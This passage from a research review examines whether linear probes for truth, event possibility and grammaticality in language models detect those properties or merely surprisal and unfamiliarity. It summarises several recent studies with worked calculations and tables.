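where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If d is 2.5 and σ is 1, the AUROC is 0.96. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither d nor σ, so the AUROC stays at 0.96. If d halves or σ doubles, it falls to 0.81.

The falling AUROC could come from either a truth detector or a surprise detector. Typing errors add more surprisal to some statements than to others, which would increase σ for a surprise detector. They may also make statements harder for the model to interpret, which would reduce d for a truth detector.

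A better test would apply one fixed probe to both clean and altered text. A probe that detects surprise and was trained on clean statements should give lower truth scores to misspelt ones, whether they are true or false, and classify many of the true ones as false. Retraining the probe hides this shift because each new probe has its own threshold.

Some altered statements were probably harder to understand. A random change can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, or change a fact. True-False contains statements such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1", which becomes false if a typing error replaces the 1 with a 7. The label would then be wrong, and we couldn't expect a detector to match it. The models' own answers also got worse on altered text, as expected if they understood it less well.

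Haller and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. The neural network probe's slope was −0.67 for these questions and −0.53 for the full set, so missing knowledge does not explain the decline. But the model may have known the answer to the original question and been unable to follow the altered one.

Differences between MMLU topics are also evidence against a simple link between perplexity and separation. Before any alteration, marketing questions had an average perplexity of 15.4 and an AUROC of 0.91, while professional medicine questions had a perplexity of only 5.0 and an AUROC of 0.77. World history started at an AUROC of 0.83 and had one of the steepest slopes, −2.04, but its questions were also exceptionally long, averaging 238 words. Electrical engineering had a slope of just −0.20, partly because its AUROC started at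 0.64 and had little room to fall.

Translation lowered the AUROC considerably but hardly changed perplexity, so something other than average surprise must have weakened the separation between true and false statements. The model may represent truth less clearly in French and Spanish, or represent it at different layers. The translation program may also have introduced errors.

Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the retrained probes, but it made the models' own answers worse. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth are robust to negation and that the probes Levinstein and Herrmann tested failed because of how they were trained. However, a probe trained only on negated statements can learn to score mismatched words as true, which weakens their evidence. Ruling this out would require testing a single probe on affirmative and negated statements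 together.

### False statements as expected as true ones

Many false statements in True-False are absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", because Azaria and Mitchell mostly made false statements by replacing part of a true one with a random alternative. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) used a five-step procedure in which the model under study helped choose more plausible alternatives.

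1. Take a true statement, such as one giving the country of a city, and insert every other country from the dataset to produce false candidates.
2. Calculate the model's perplexity for each version.
3. Discard the fact unless the true version is among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, since otherwise the model may not know it.
4. Keep only the false candidates whose perplexity is less than 1.1 times that of the true version.
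5. Choose one of these at random, with somewhat higher odds for those with lower perplexity.

For example, if the true version has a perplexity of 20, candidates at 18 and 21 stay in and one at 40 drops out. For the random choice, the researchers rescale perplexity from 0 for the lowest version to 1 for the highest, and weight each candidate by e to the minus that value. If the versions' perplexities run from 18 to 118, the candidates at 18 and 21 get weights of 1 and 0.97, so their odds are almost equal.

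The resulting true and false statements had similar average perplexities, often lower for the false ones. A detector based on perplexity should therefore do no better than guessing. Servedio and colleagues trained neural network probes on all topics but one and tested them on the remaining topic. At layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, average accuracy on the original statements was 83%. On the new, more plausible statements, it was 74% for probes trained on the original statements and 77% for probes trained on the new ones.

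Low plausibility evidently made the original test easier, but most of the probes' success remained without it. Accuracy varied widely by topic. Probes trained on the new statements correctly classified 93% of statements about cities but only 63% of those about animals. Probes on the other model, OPT-6.7b, did worse on both sets, with a best average accuracy of 71% on the original statements and 65% on the plausible ones.

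The matching is not exact. In a statement of 12 tokens, a perplexity 10% higher adds 12 × ln(1.1), or about 1.1, to the total surprisal, all of which may fall on the critical word. This is small compared with the difference of 6.7 between "France" and "Japan" in the opening example. The false version also often had the lower perplexity, so a detector based on surprise would frequently misclassify the statements. Servedio and colleagues also found that models give low perplexity to some values whatever the subject. Such values could be more common among the false statements, and a probe trained on the new set might use that pattern. But the probes trained on randomly chosen falsehoods had no such pattern to learn, and they still reached 74%.

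The probes did much worse on text that the models wrote themselves. Servedio and colleagues asked each model trivia questions ten times each and kept the questions it answered correctly about half the time. Another language model labeled the answers by comparing them with the official ones. For Llama 2-7b, the probes' average accuracy was between 56% and 59%, depending on the layer. A surprise detector would do poorly here because the model produced both the right and the wrong answers itself. A truth detector would also do poorly, because a model that gives a wrong answer half the time may not encode which answer is right.

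### Statements the model cannot judge

Standard truth probes classify every statement as true or false, although a model may have no basis for either label. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* adds a third class, "neither", and tests it on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The statements are about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, and about half contain "not".

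The "neither" statements contain invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A program recorded how often short letter sequences follow each other in real names, then built new names with the same frequencies. The researchers removed any names that exist. For cities, they checked 500 names against a geographical database and a web search, which left 219.

The study's probe is sAwMIL (sparse aware multiple-instance learning). Unlike most truth probes, it examines every token in a statement, because the model may represent truth most clearly before the full stop.

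1. Treat each statement as a bag of token activations and label the whole bag as true or not true.
2. Find a first direction that separates at least some tokens in the true bags from the tokens in all the other bags.
3. Score every token in the true bags along this direction and select the highest-scoring ones.
4. Among these, keep only tokens from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".
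5. Train a standard linear classifier to separate the tokens that are left from all other tokens.

The researchers repeated these steps for "false" and "neither", then converted the three scores g₁, g₂ and g₃ into probabilities:

p_k = exp(α_k g_k + β_k) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ gⱼ + βⱼ)

where the α and β values are fitted constants. Finally, a method called conformal prediction decides when the probe should abstain. It gives each possible label y a score for how poorly it fits:

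s(y) = [1 − (p_y − highest other probability)] / 2

If the probabilities are 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither, the scores are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.8. The probe rejects a label if its score is higher than about 90% of the scores that correct labels received on a separate set of statements. It gives an answer only if exactly one label remains.

This probe recognised at least 95% of the statements about invented things in every model and on every topic. For city statements in Llama-3-8B, it classified 87% of the true ones as true and 1% as false, and abstained on the other 12%.

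The paper also concludes that models do not always encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. If they did, the "true" and "false" probes should work equally well at each layer. The researchers added up each probe's performance layer by layer and found the layer where the running total reached half its final value. That layer was often the same for both probes in chat models, but often differed somewhat in base models, which have no chat training.

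The difference in layers is modest evidence for separate mechanisms. It would be a mistake to infer them merely because the "true" and "false" directions are not exact opposites. Suppose the activation of a statement is

x = t·u + k·w + m

where t is 1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for unknown content, k is 1 for familiar content and 0 for unknown content, and m is the same for every statement. There is only one truth direction here, u, and one familiarity direction, w. With classes of equal size, subtracting the average of the other two classes gives

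true: 1.5u + 0.5w  
false: −1.5u + 0.5w  
neither: −w

If u and w are at right angles and w is three times as long as u, the directions for "true" and "false" are also at right angles. A symmetric truth signal can therefore look asymmetric when a model also represents familiarity.

The "neither" probe does appear to detect unfamiliarity. It often performed well at earlier layers than the other two probes did, which the researchers link to rare or unfamiliar combinations of tokens. It also sometimes responded to "Staakess" before the sentence had made any claim. In Llama-3-8B, statements about moniliasis, a real infection with an uncommon name, lay close to the "neither" region.

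### Relabelling inventions and fiction

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how unknown content affects a probe's boundary. They used the same 16 models and three topics and added statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". A model has probably read a lot about Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, but nothing about Staakess.

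They first trained a sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled the statements about invented things as true, trained the probe again and compared the two boundaries. They did the same with fiction and, as a control, with random vectors that resembled activations statistically. Each boundary consists of the points z where

w·z + b = 0

Here w is the probe's direction, not the familiarity direction above. The cosine between the old and new w shows how far the boundary turned (1 means no turn, and 0 means a right angle), and the change in b shows how far it shifted. The next table gives the percentage of real true statements that the probe classified differently after retraining.

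| Topic | Inventions relabelled | Fiction relabelled | Random vectors relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.8 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Uses of medicines | 12.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Word definitions | 40.6 | 8.2 | 7.3 |

(Calculated from the counts in the paper, the figure for fiction in word definitions is 9.0.) Inventions had the largest effect on every topic, and for word definitions they rotated the boundary by almost 90 degrees in some models. A third of the true definitions lost their "true" label.

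The positions of the activations help explain this. Dies and colleagues measured how far the values in one set of activations would have to move to match another set. For cities, the average distance from true statements was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for inventions and 2.28 for fiction. A probe can reclassify a distant group without changing how it classifies the rest. Inventions are so close to statements about real things that grouping them with the true ones also changes how the probe classifies the real statements.

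Dies and colleagues conclude that the boundary's stability depends more on familiarity with the content than on its wording. The number of relabelled statements may also matter. The word-definition data contained 3,500 statements about inventions but only 2,469 true ones, so after relabelling, most statements in the true class were about inventions. The fiction set was smaller, with 2,448 statements. For medicines, however, the invention and fiction sets were closer in size (1,000 and 804), and inventions still changed about nine times as many labels as fiction did.

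Wording is also difficult to rule out as an explanation, because names from fiction had different letter patterns from real names, while the invented names closely matched real ones. But familiarity explains the results for cities better than spelling does, because statements about fictional cities were the furthest from true statements in activation space even though their names differed least from real ones in letter patterns.

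### Where a two-class probe puts unknown content

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* also tested a difference-in-means probe trained only on true and false statements, with an adjustment for how the activations vary. Conformal prediction let the probe reject statements whose scores were unlike those of either class. Ideally, it would have rejected all statements about invented things. The table shows how it handled those about cities in six of the models.

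| Model | Called true | Called false | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 67% | 14% | 19% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 50% | 46% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 71% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 6% | 59% | 35% |

A probe that treated everything unfamiliar as false would have classified most of these statements as false in every model. The actual probe classified more of them as true than false in at least eight of the 16 models. Which label it favours can also change with the topic. In Llama3-Med42-8B, a Llama model with medical training, the probe classified 83% of the statements about invented medicines as false but 59% of those about invented words as true. Half of the training statements contained "not", so truth and expectedness were probably only weakly correlated in them. A probe trained on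 affirmative statements alone might classify more unfamiliar statements as false.

The model with a truth direction u and a familiarity direction w suggests why the results are so inconsistent. If a probe with direction θ has its threshold halfway between familiar true and familiar false statements, the score of an unknown statement relative to that threshold is

−θ·w

All the training statements have familiar content, so training doesn't control this quantity, which depends on how the model happens to arrange the two directions. Two probes with the same accuracy on ordinary statements can therefore treat statements about unknown things in opposite ways. Matching the training statements for surprisal would not prevent this, so unfamiliarity is a separate confound from surprisal.

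The difference could be large for a monitor. Suppose a monitor is run on 10,000 statements, of which 9,400 are true and familiar, 100 are false and familiar, and 500 are true but concern things absent from the model's training data, such as a company's internal projects. Suppose also that each probe flags these 500 at the same rate as it flagged statements about the invented cities. The probe for Llama-3-8B flagged 93% of false city statements and 2% of true ones as false, so it would catch 93 falsehoods and raise 298 false alarms, 110 of them about unknown things. The probe for Llama-3.2-3B would catch 89 falsehoods and raise 543 false alarms, 355 of them about unknown things.

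A probe that tends to label unknown content as true, like the one for Llama-3-8B, raises fewer such alarms but would miss most falsehoods about the same projects. A system could use a "neither" class to send such statements to a human or to a search of the company's records. The class's success rate of 95% or more may not hold for real names, because the same program generated the invented names in the training and test sets.

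## Improbable, impossible and meaningless events

A city called Staakess could exist, and there is nothing odd about a city being in a country. Other sentences are unlikely because of the events they describe. People sometimes chill a drink using snow, but nobody could do it using fire, and "chilling a drink using yesterday" hardly describes an event. If a model's activations encoded only surprise, these phrases would all fall on a single scale.

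Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 sets of phrases of this kind, each set sharing a beginning but with different endings. An impossible ending breaks a physical constraint, and an inconceivable one puts an abstract noun where the phrase needs a physical thing. They asked 149 people to sort the phrases into the four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable, and 50 others to rate how likely each event was, from 0 to 100.

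| Category | Example | Answers that matched the category | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Chilling a drink using ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | Chilling a drink using snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | Chilling a drink using fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | Chilling a drink using yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

Most mismatches were between neighbouring categories. For example, people called improbable phrases probable 36% of the time, and impossible ones nonsense 24% of the time. The ratings for impossible and inconceivable events did not differ significantly, but people could usually tell the two apart when sorting them, so they must have used something other than perceived likelihood.

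### What probability alone can distinguish

Hu and colleagues then measured each ending's surprisal, averaged over its tokens, in five language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B. In every model, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable. It was highest for an extra set of ungrammatical endings, such as "chilling a drink using onto".

The frequency of the endings does not explain this order. Inconceivable endings were more common in ordinary text than the other meaningful ones, which should have lowered their surprisal. A program that estimated probabilities by counting word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the four categories. The language models had evidently learned something more general than which phrases are common.

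However, these averages do not always fall in this order. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) found higher surprisal for semantically odd sentences than for ungrammatical ones, the reverse of Hu and colleagues' result.

Probability also identifies the more plausible event less reliably when both events are possible. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared sentences that contain the same words in a different order. In pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", where the second event is impossible, five models gave the possible event the higher probability 93 to 98% of the time. In pairs like "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", where the second event is only less likely,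 they gave the likelier event the higher probability only 74 to 84% of the time. Human raters favoured the likelier event in 95% of these pairs.

Some of this drop reflects a smaller difference between the events in each pair. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's plausibility ratings for the two events differed by an average of 0.78 in pairs with an impossible event and 0.38 in the others.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, made the test much harder by varying how closely a word is related to its sentence. For example, they ended "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" with "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". A patient or a guest could discover a cure, though neither typically would, whereas a medication or a stamp could not. Only "patient" and "medication" are related to the rest of the sentence. The table shows how often two of the models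 gave the possible sentence the higher probability, over 154 pairs of each kind.

| Possible word | Impossible word | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related ("patient") | Unrelated ("stamp") | 97% | 97% |
| Related ("patient") | Related ("medication") | 79% | 73% |
| Unrelated ("guest") | Unrelated ("stamp") | 79% | 75% |
| Unrelated ("guest") | Related ("medication") | 31% | 17% |

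Accuracy in the last row is far below the 50% expected from guessing. All the models in the study scored between 17% and 43% on these English pairs, and those tested in Mandarin scored between 22% and 50%. Increasing model size did not help. In a separate test of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy on these pairs never rose above chance during training.

But the two middle rows show that the probabilities do carry information about possibility. As a rough approximation, the possible word's average advantage in log probability is

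advantage = p + r·(R_possible − R_impossible)

where R is 1 for a related word and 0 for an unrelated one, p is the effect of possibility and r is the effect of relatedness. When both words are equally related, the advantage is p, which must be positive to explain scores of 73 to 79%. In the last row it is p − r, so r must be larger than p. The models' probabilities depend on both, and relatedness matters more.

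This helps to reconcile the three studies. Hu and colleagues did not choose impossible endings that fit the topic better than the improbable ones, so relatedness was less likely to mislead the models. They also suggest that their improbable events were physically odd, while many of Kauf and colleagues' were socially odd in ways that a little context could explain. For example, a boy might well tutor a nanny in his own language. Hu and colleagues also mainly compared averages, which can follow the expected order even when many individual phrases do not. Surprisal varied widely among their impossible and inconceivable phrases, although people rated nearly all of the events close to zero.

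### Directions for different kinds of unlikelihood

A model's output probability combines everything that makes a word more or less expected, but the model might represent an event's possibility separately at an earlier stage. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a representation in 11 models, using the phrases from *Shades of Zero* written as full sentences, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer."

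For each two categories, they took the activations at the final full stop of paired sentences and averaged the differences:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Here h(x) is the activation of sentence x at one layer, and xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the two sentences of pair i, such as an improbable one and an impossible one. Lepori and colleagues call v a modal difference vector. Averaging the differences gives the same result as subtracting the averages, so v is the direction of a difference-in-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark used for truth.

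The researchers classified each new pair by checking which sentence had the larger value of h(x)·v. This is easier than classifying a single sentence, because it needs no threshold and the effect of the shared wording largely cancels out.

They chose the layer by cross-validation. They split the pairs into five parts, calculated v from four of them, tested it on the fifth and repeated this for each part. The layer with the best average accuracy won, and they recalculated v there from all the pairs. Then they tested the vectors on three other datasets:

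- One contains events that are impossible for biological and other reasons, such as being born with two wings.
- Another contains the sentences that Michaelov and colleagues used.
- The third contains Kauf and colleagues' sentences with swapped words.

Lepori and colleagues label sentences such as "The laptop bought the teacher" inconceivable, whereas the two earlier studies call them impossible.

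The study compared the vectors with three baselines. One was the total log probability of each sentence under the same model, a kind of baseline missing from the Geometry of Truth experiments. The others were random directions and the top three principal components, which are the directions along which activations varied most on ordinary Wikipedia text.

In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the modal difference vectors matched or beat sentence probability at distinguishing every pair of categories that occurred together in the test data. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports accuracy of roughly 85% even for the hardest distinction, between improbable and impossible events.

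The pairs designed to mislead are the most informative. "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" is odd but possible. Replacing "traveler" with "microscope" makes the sentence absurd, although "microscope" fits the topic better. Sentence probability was systematically wrong about such pairs, while the vectors were reliable. Principal components also did well on them but failed on sentences with swapped words, where both probability and the vectors succeeded.

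A probe that measured only the sentence's total surprisal would have made the same mistakes as sentence probability. The activations at the full stop must therefore contain information about the event that the model's probability for the sentence does not reliably reflect. The vectors also succeed on swapped words, so they cannot be responding only to which words are present.

It is less clear what the vectors respond to instead. In the phrases used to build them, every inconceivable ending was an abstract noun, so the vectors for that category could have been detecting abstractness. This can't explain their success with laptops and microscopes, which are concrete. But none of the three test datasets contains both impossible and inconceivable sentences, so the vector that separates those two was tested only on phrases like the ones used to build it. That vector's scores correlated mainly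 with how easily people could picture a sentence and how much it made them think of physical objects or places, which fits abstractness at least as well as inconceivability.

### Smaller models and the order of learning

Results were mixed in the six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The vectors did worse than sentence probability at separating probable from inconceivable sentences. Lepori and colleagues conclude that these models have no single direction that represents both misplaced abstract nouns and objects that act like people. A small model may still represent each kind of error separately.

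Distinctions appeared in the same order in larger models, in later layers and over the course of training (which the researchers tracked in one model, OLMo-2-7B):

1. inconceivable sentences against all the others
2. probable against impossible
3. probable against improbable
4. improbable against impossible

Hu and colleagues had found much the same order in surprisal during the training of a related model. A vector that merely tracked surprisal would probably show this order too, so the order does not help distinguish the vectors from surprise. Model size is more informative, because the vectors improved with size while the differences in surprisal between categories had not changed substantially.

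### Human judgements of borderline events

Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the vectors could predict how people judge individual events. They scored each sentence along three vectors and trained a logistic regression to predict the share of people who would choose each answer from those scores. They left the sentence being predicted out of the training data. These are the results for some events with Gemma 2 9B, alongside those from a regression that used only sentence probability.

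| "Someone is about to ..." | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from probability | People who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| clean a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

Sentence probability barely distinguishes going five hours without sleep from going five years without it. The vectors separate the two and place five days in between, as people do. The comparison somewhat favours the vectors because they supply three numbers per sentence rather than one. However, three random directions or three principal components also did worse than the vectors, so the extra numbers alone do not explain the advantage.

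### Steering a model towards the impossible

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect what a model writes by adding them to the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used 30 unfinished sentences and added each vector, multiplied by five, at every token while the model wrote a continuation. Without steering, Gemma completed "Someone fed the child with a" with endings such as "spoon" and "bottle of milk". Steering towards impossible events produced "song" and "video game", and steering towards inconceivable ones produced "smile".

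The method was unreliable. When the researchers steered Llama towards inconceivable endings for "Someone hit the ball with a", the results included "bat" and "club". Steering Gemma towards impossible ways to measure furniture produced "laser", although a laser can measure furniture.

The researchers measured how surprising the steered text was to the unsteered model. Surprisal was lowest for unsteered text and rose for text steered towards improbable, then impossible, then inconceivable events. This confirms that the vectors affect the output, but it is weak evidence that they represent possibility. A vector for surprise would also make the text more surprising, and so might any large enough disturbance. The comparison was with unsteered text, so it doesn't show what random vectors of the same length would do. A better test would be to ask people to sort the steered sentences into the four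 categories.

### Possible events and false statements

None of the four categories consists of statements that are possible but false. "Someone cooled a drink with snow" describes something unlikely to happen on a given evening, but the sentence is almost certainly true because somebody has done it. "Someone cooled a drink with fire" is false. Read literally, the improbable sentences in this dataset are mostly true and the impossible ones are false, so the vector that separates them might partly be a truth direction, and a truth probe might partly detect impossibility.

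*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) studied contradictions, paradoxes and conceptual puzzles in Gemma 3 4B. A probe distinguished them from coherent statements with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.79, compared with at most 0.54 for classifiers that used only the statements' length or wording. But the probe cannot show how impossibility relates to ordinary falsehood, because most of the coherent statements are neither clearly true nor clearly false. For example, "A square is drawn inside a circle" does not refer to any particular square or circle.

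Lee also asked the model to label each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It labelled 58 of the 85 statements paradoxical, including half of the 24 direct contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements. Lee suggests that the model detects that something is wrong with a statement more readily than it identifies the problem.

Researchers could compare the two signals directly by training a truth probe and a probe for improbable events on the same model, then testing both on false statements about ordinary events and true statements about extraordinary ones. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" is false (she was born in Warsaw), though many people are born in Paris. "Roy Sullivan was struck by lightning seven times" is true (Sullivan was an American park ranger). If the model has learned both facts, the truth probe should rate the second statement as truer,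 while the probe for improbable events should rate it as less likely.

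## Ungrammatical sentences

"The key to the cabinets are on the table" breaks a rule of English, because the verb should agree with "key". People often make this mistake when a plural noun comes just before the verb. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, compare the sentence with a grammatical one, about a key so rusty that it no longer fits into the keyhole. They cite a factor of 146 trillion between the probabilities GPT-2 gives the two. (They name the grammatical sentence as the likelier one. This is almost certainly a slip, since they use the pair to show that an ungrammatical sentence can be far more probable.)

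Length could explain the whole gap. The grammatical sentence has nine more words, and a factor of 146 trillion is a difference in surprisal of 32.6 nats, or 3.6 per extra word, which is unremarkable. In lecture slides, Futrell (2026) gives a fairer comparison between two four-word sentences. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, so the ungrammatical one is about 64 times more probable. "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" is only about 3.25 times as probable as the same sentence with "key". Word choice can affect a sentence's probability much more than a grammatical error does.

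Researchers who look for grammaticality in a model's activations therefore face much the same confound as those who look for truth. They can test for it directly by training a probe on data where the usual correlation between grammaticality and probability is reversed.

### Why probability works better for pairs

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a sentence s as

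P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

The sum runs over every message m that a writer might want to express and over both values of g, which is 1 if the writer follows the rules of grammar and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that writers make an error with a small probability ε, and that an error can take K equally likely forms. If the same message lies behind a correct sentence and a version with one error, their probabilities are roughly

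correct: (1 − ε) · P(m)  
one error: ε · (1 − ε) · P(m) / K

Dividing the correct version's probability by the ungrammatical version's gives K/ε, because P(m) cancels. With ε = 0.01 and K = 10, the correct version is 1,000 times more probable. But an ungrammatical sentence is ten times more probable than a correct sentence whose message is 10,000 times rarer.

GPT-2 assigns higher surprisal to the grammatical sentence "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B on several sets of English sentences. Within minimal pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled all the sentences and used probability to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones, the AUROC never exceeded 0.75, even after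 they adjusted for length and word frequency.

Pairing cannot help in the same way with truth, because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" express different messages, and the difference in probability comes mainly from those messages. Researchers studying truth have to measure probability and control for it another way.

### Unusual activations in BERT-type models

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, tested whether grammatical errors, semantic anomalies and implausible events leave different traces inside three models that are now several generations old: BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They ran 1,000 ordinary sentences through each model and fitted a multivariate normal distribution, which is a bell curve in many dimensions, to the activations at each layer. They then gave each token of a new sentence the score

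G = −log p(y) = ½d² + constant

where y is the token's activation and d is its distance from the average, measured relative to how much activations normally vary. For a single activation with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 6 lies three standard deviations away and adds 4.5 to the score. Li, Zhu and colleagues call G "surprisal", but it measures how unusual the activations are, not how improbable the word is.

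In RoBERTa, which has 12 layers, sentences with a wrongly inflected word generally stood out from layer 3 or 4, and sentences with semantic anomalies from about layer 9. Sentences that described implausible events did not stand out at any layer.

The table compares two ways of picking out the anomalous sentence in a pair. One uses G at layer 11, the layer that had worked best on a general grammar benchmark. The other uses the probability RoBERTa assigns to the critical word when that word is masked.

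| Anomaly | Example | Correct by G | Correct by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | The cats won't eating the food | 100% | 100% |
| Semantic | The cats won't bake the food | 84% | 100% |
| Implausible | Prosecutors accuse sheriffs | 49% | 94% |

RoBERTa's predictions thus distinguish "sheriffs" from "defendants" well, although its activations are no more unusual for one than for the other. "Dutch trains are white" is more like the sentence about sheriffs than the ones about cats, so a detector of unusual activations would probably miss it. A truth probe could still catch it, because the probe measures activations along one particular direction, and true and false statements could differ along a direction in which the activations of ordinary text also vary.

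The order of the layers is not entirely consistent. Sentences like "The pilot amazed the airplane" are semantic anomalies, but they stood out in early layers. In BERT and XLNet, only the grammatical errors stood out at all. Li, Zhu and colleagues warn against dividing the layers neatly between grammar and meaning, because the similar division between the P600 and the N400 did not hold up.

### A probe trained on damaged sentences

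Wang and colleagues trained probes to recognise grammaticality directly. They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and Project Gutenberg's books and damaged each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. For example, shuffling turned "Have you been reading Spencer?" into "you reading Spencer Have been?" Some damaged sentences can still be grammatical by chance, but Claude Opus 4.6 judged only 6% of a sample of 5,000 to be grammatical.

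For each of six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of each sentence. They tested it on three benchmarks whose errors were mostly subtler than the damage in the training data. BLiMP has minimal pairs built from templates, CoLA has example sentences from the linguistics literature, and SyntaxGym has sets of sentences that test particular rules. These are the 95% confidence intervals for Llama 3.1 8B, where "probability" means the average log probability per token.

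| Test | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, accuracy within pairs | 78% | 84–85% |
| BLiMP, AUROC for all sentences | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 |
| CoLA, AUROC | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUROC | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 |

The probe had a higher AUROC than probability on all three benchmarks in every model, though only slightly for OLMo-3-7B on SyntaxGym. Within pairs, however, probability was more accurate in all six models on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words the reader can fill in, and on mismatched pronouns, as in "The cats licked itself".

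But the probe was substantially worse than probability at picking the plausible sentence when both were grammatical, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe therefore does not simply detect any kind of oddness.

The probe's scores had a rank correlation with sentence probability of 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP, 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA and 0.09 to 0.30 on SyntaxGym, depending on the model. Even a perfect grammar probe's scores would show some correlation, because grammatical sentences are more probable on average. A low correlation is also weaker evidence than a test in which probability gives the wrong answer, as it did on a set of Russian sentences. Four models gave the ungrammatical sentences slightly higher probabilities overall than the grammatical ones, so the AUROC of probability was 0.44 to 0.47. The probes, trained only on English, were far from accurate, but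 they reached 0.58 to 0.65, whereas a detector of surprise should have fallen below 0.5.

Wang and colleagues also trained a linear regression to predict a sentence's average log probability from the activations at its last token, usually a punctuation mark. The regression explained 51 to 68% of the variation on the grammar benchmarks. Models evidently carry information about earlier surprises forward to the full stop, where Marks and Tegmark placed their truth probes.

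Wang and colleagues' grammar probe could have relied on sentence probability, because damaging a sentence also makes it less probable. Adding each sentence's log probability as an input did not consistently improve the probe, but the activations may already have supplied whatever was useful in it. Finding out how much a probe depends on probability requires changing the training data.

### Training against the correlation

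Li and Kim did this in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. They applied difference-in-means probes to the last layer's activations in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They usually trained each probe on 1,600 sentences and repeated this 100 times with different samples.

To count as successful, a probe had to be significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points. This margin was based on a control that tested probes just before the word that makes one sentence of a pair ungrammatical. Both sentences are grammatical so far, so there is no error to detect, and the control probes' accuracy differed from that of the shuffled-label probes by less than three points.

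Li and Kim trained probes on a mixture of examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested them on BLiMP's 67 datasets, each of which covers one type of error. The probes succeeded on 13% of the datasets in the smallest model and 94% in Qwen3-14B. Probes trained on a single BLiMP dataset also worked on many others. Most of this success remained when the researchers excluded tests on the grammatical phenomenon used in training, so the probes had detected something more general than a mismatch between subject and verb, for example.

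To separate grammaticality from probability, they built a new training set for each dataset they wanted to test:

1. Set the test dataset aside and rank the other sentences by the probability the model gives them.
2. Take grammatical sentences from the least probable 20%.
3. Take ungrammatical sentences from the most probable 20%.
4. Train a probe on these sentences and test it on the dataset set aside.

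This is a severe test because a difference-in-means probe picks up any difference in average surprisal between its two classes. In ordinary training data the ungrammatical sentences are more surprising, so the probe learns to classify surprising sentences as ungrammatical. In the new training set the grammatical sentences are more surprising, so a probe based on probability would learn the reverse. It should then do worse than chance on the test data, where surprising sentences are more often ungrammatical, although Li and Kim predicted that it would fall to chance.

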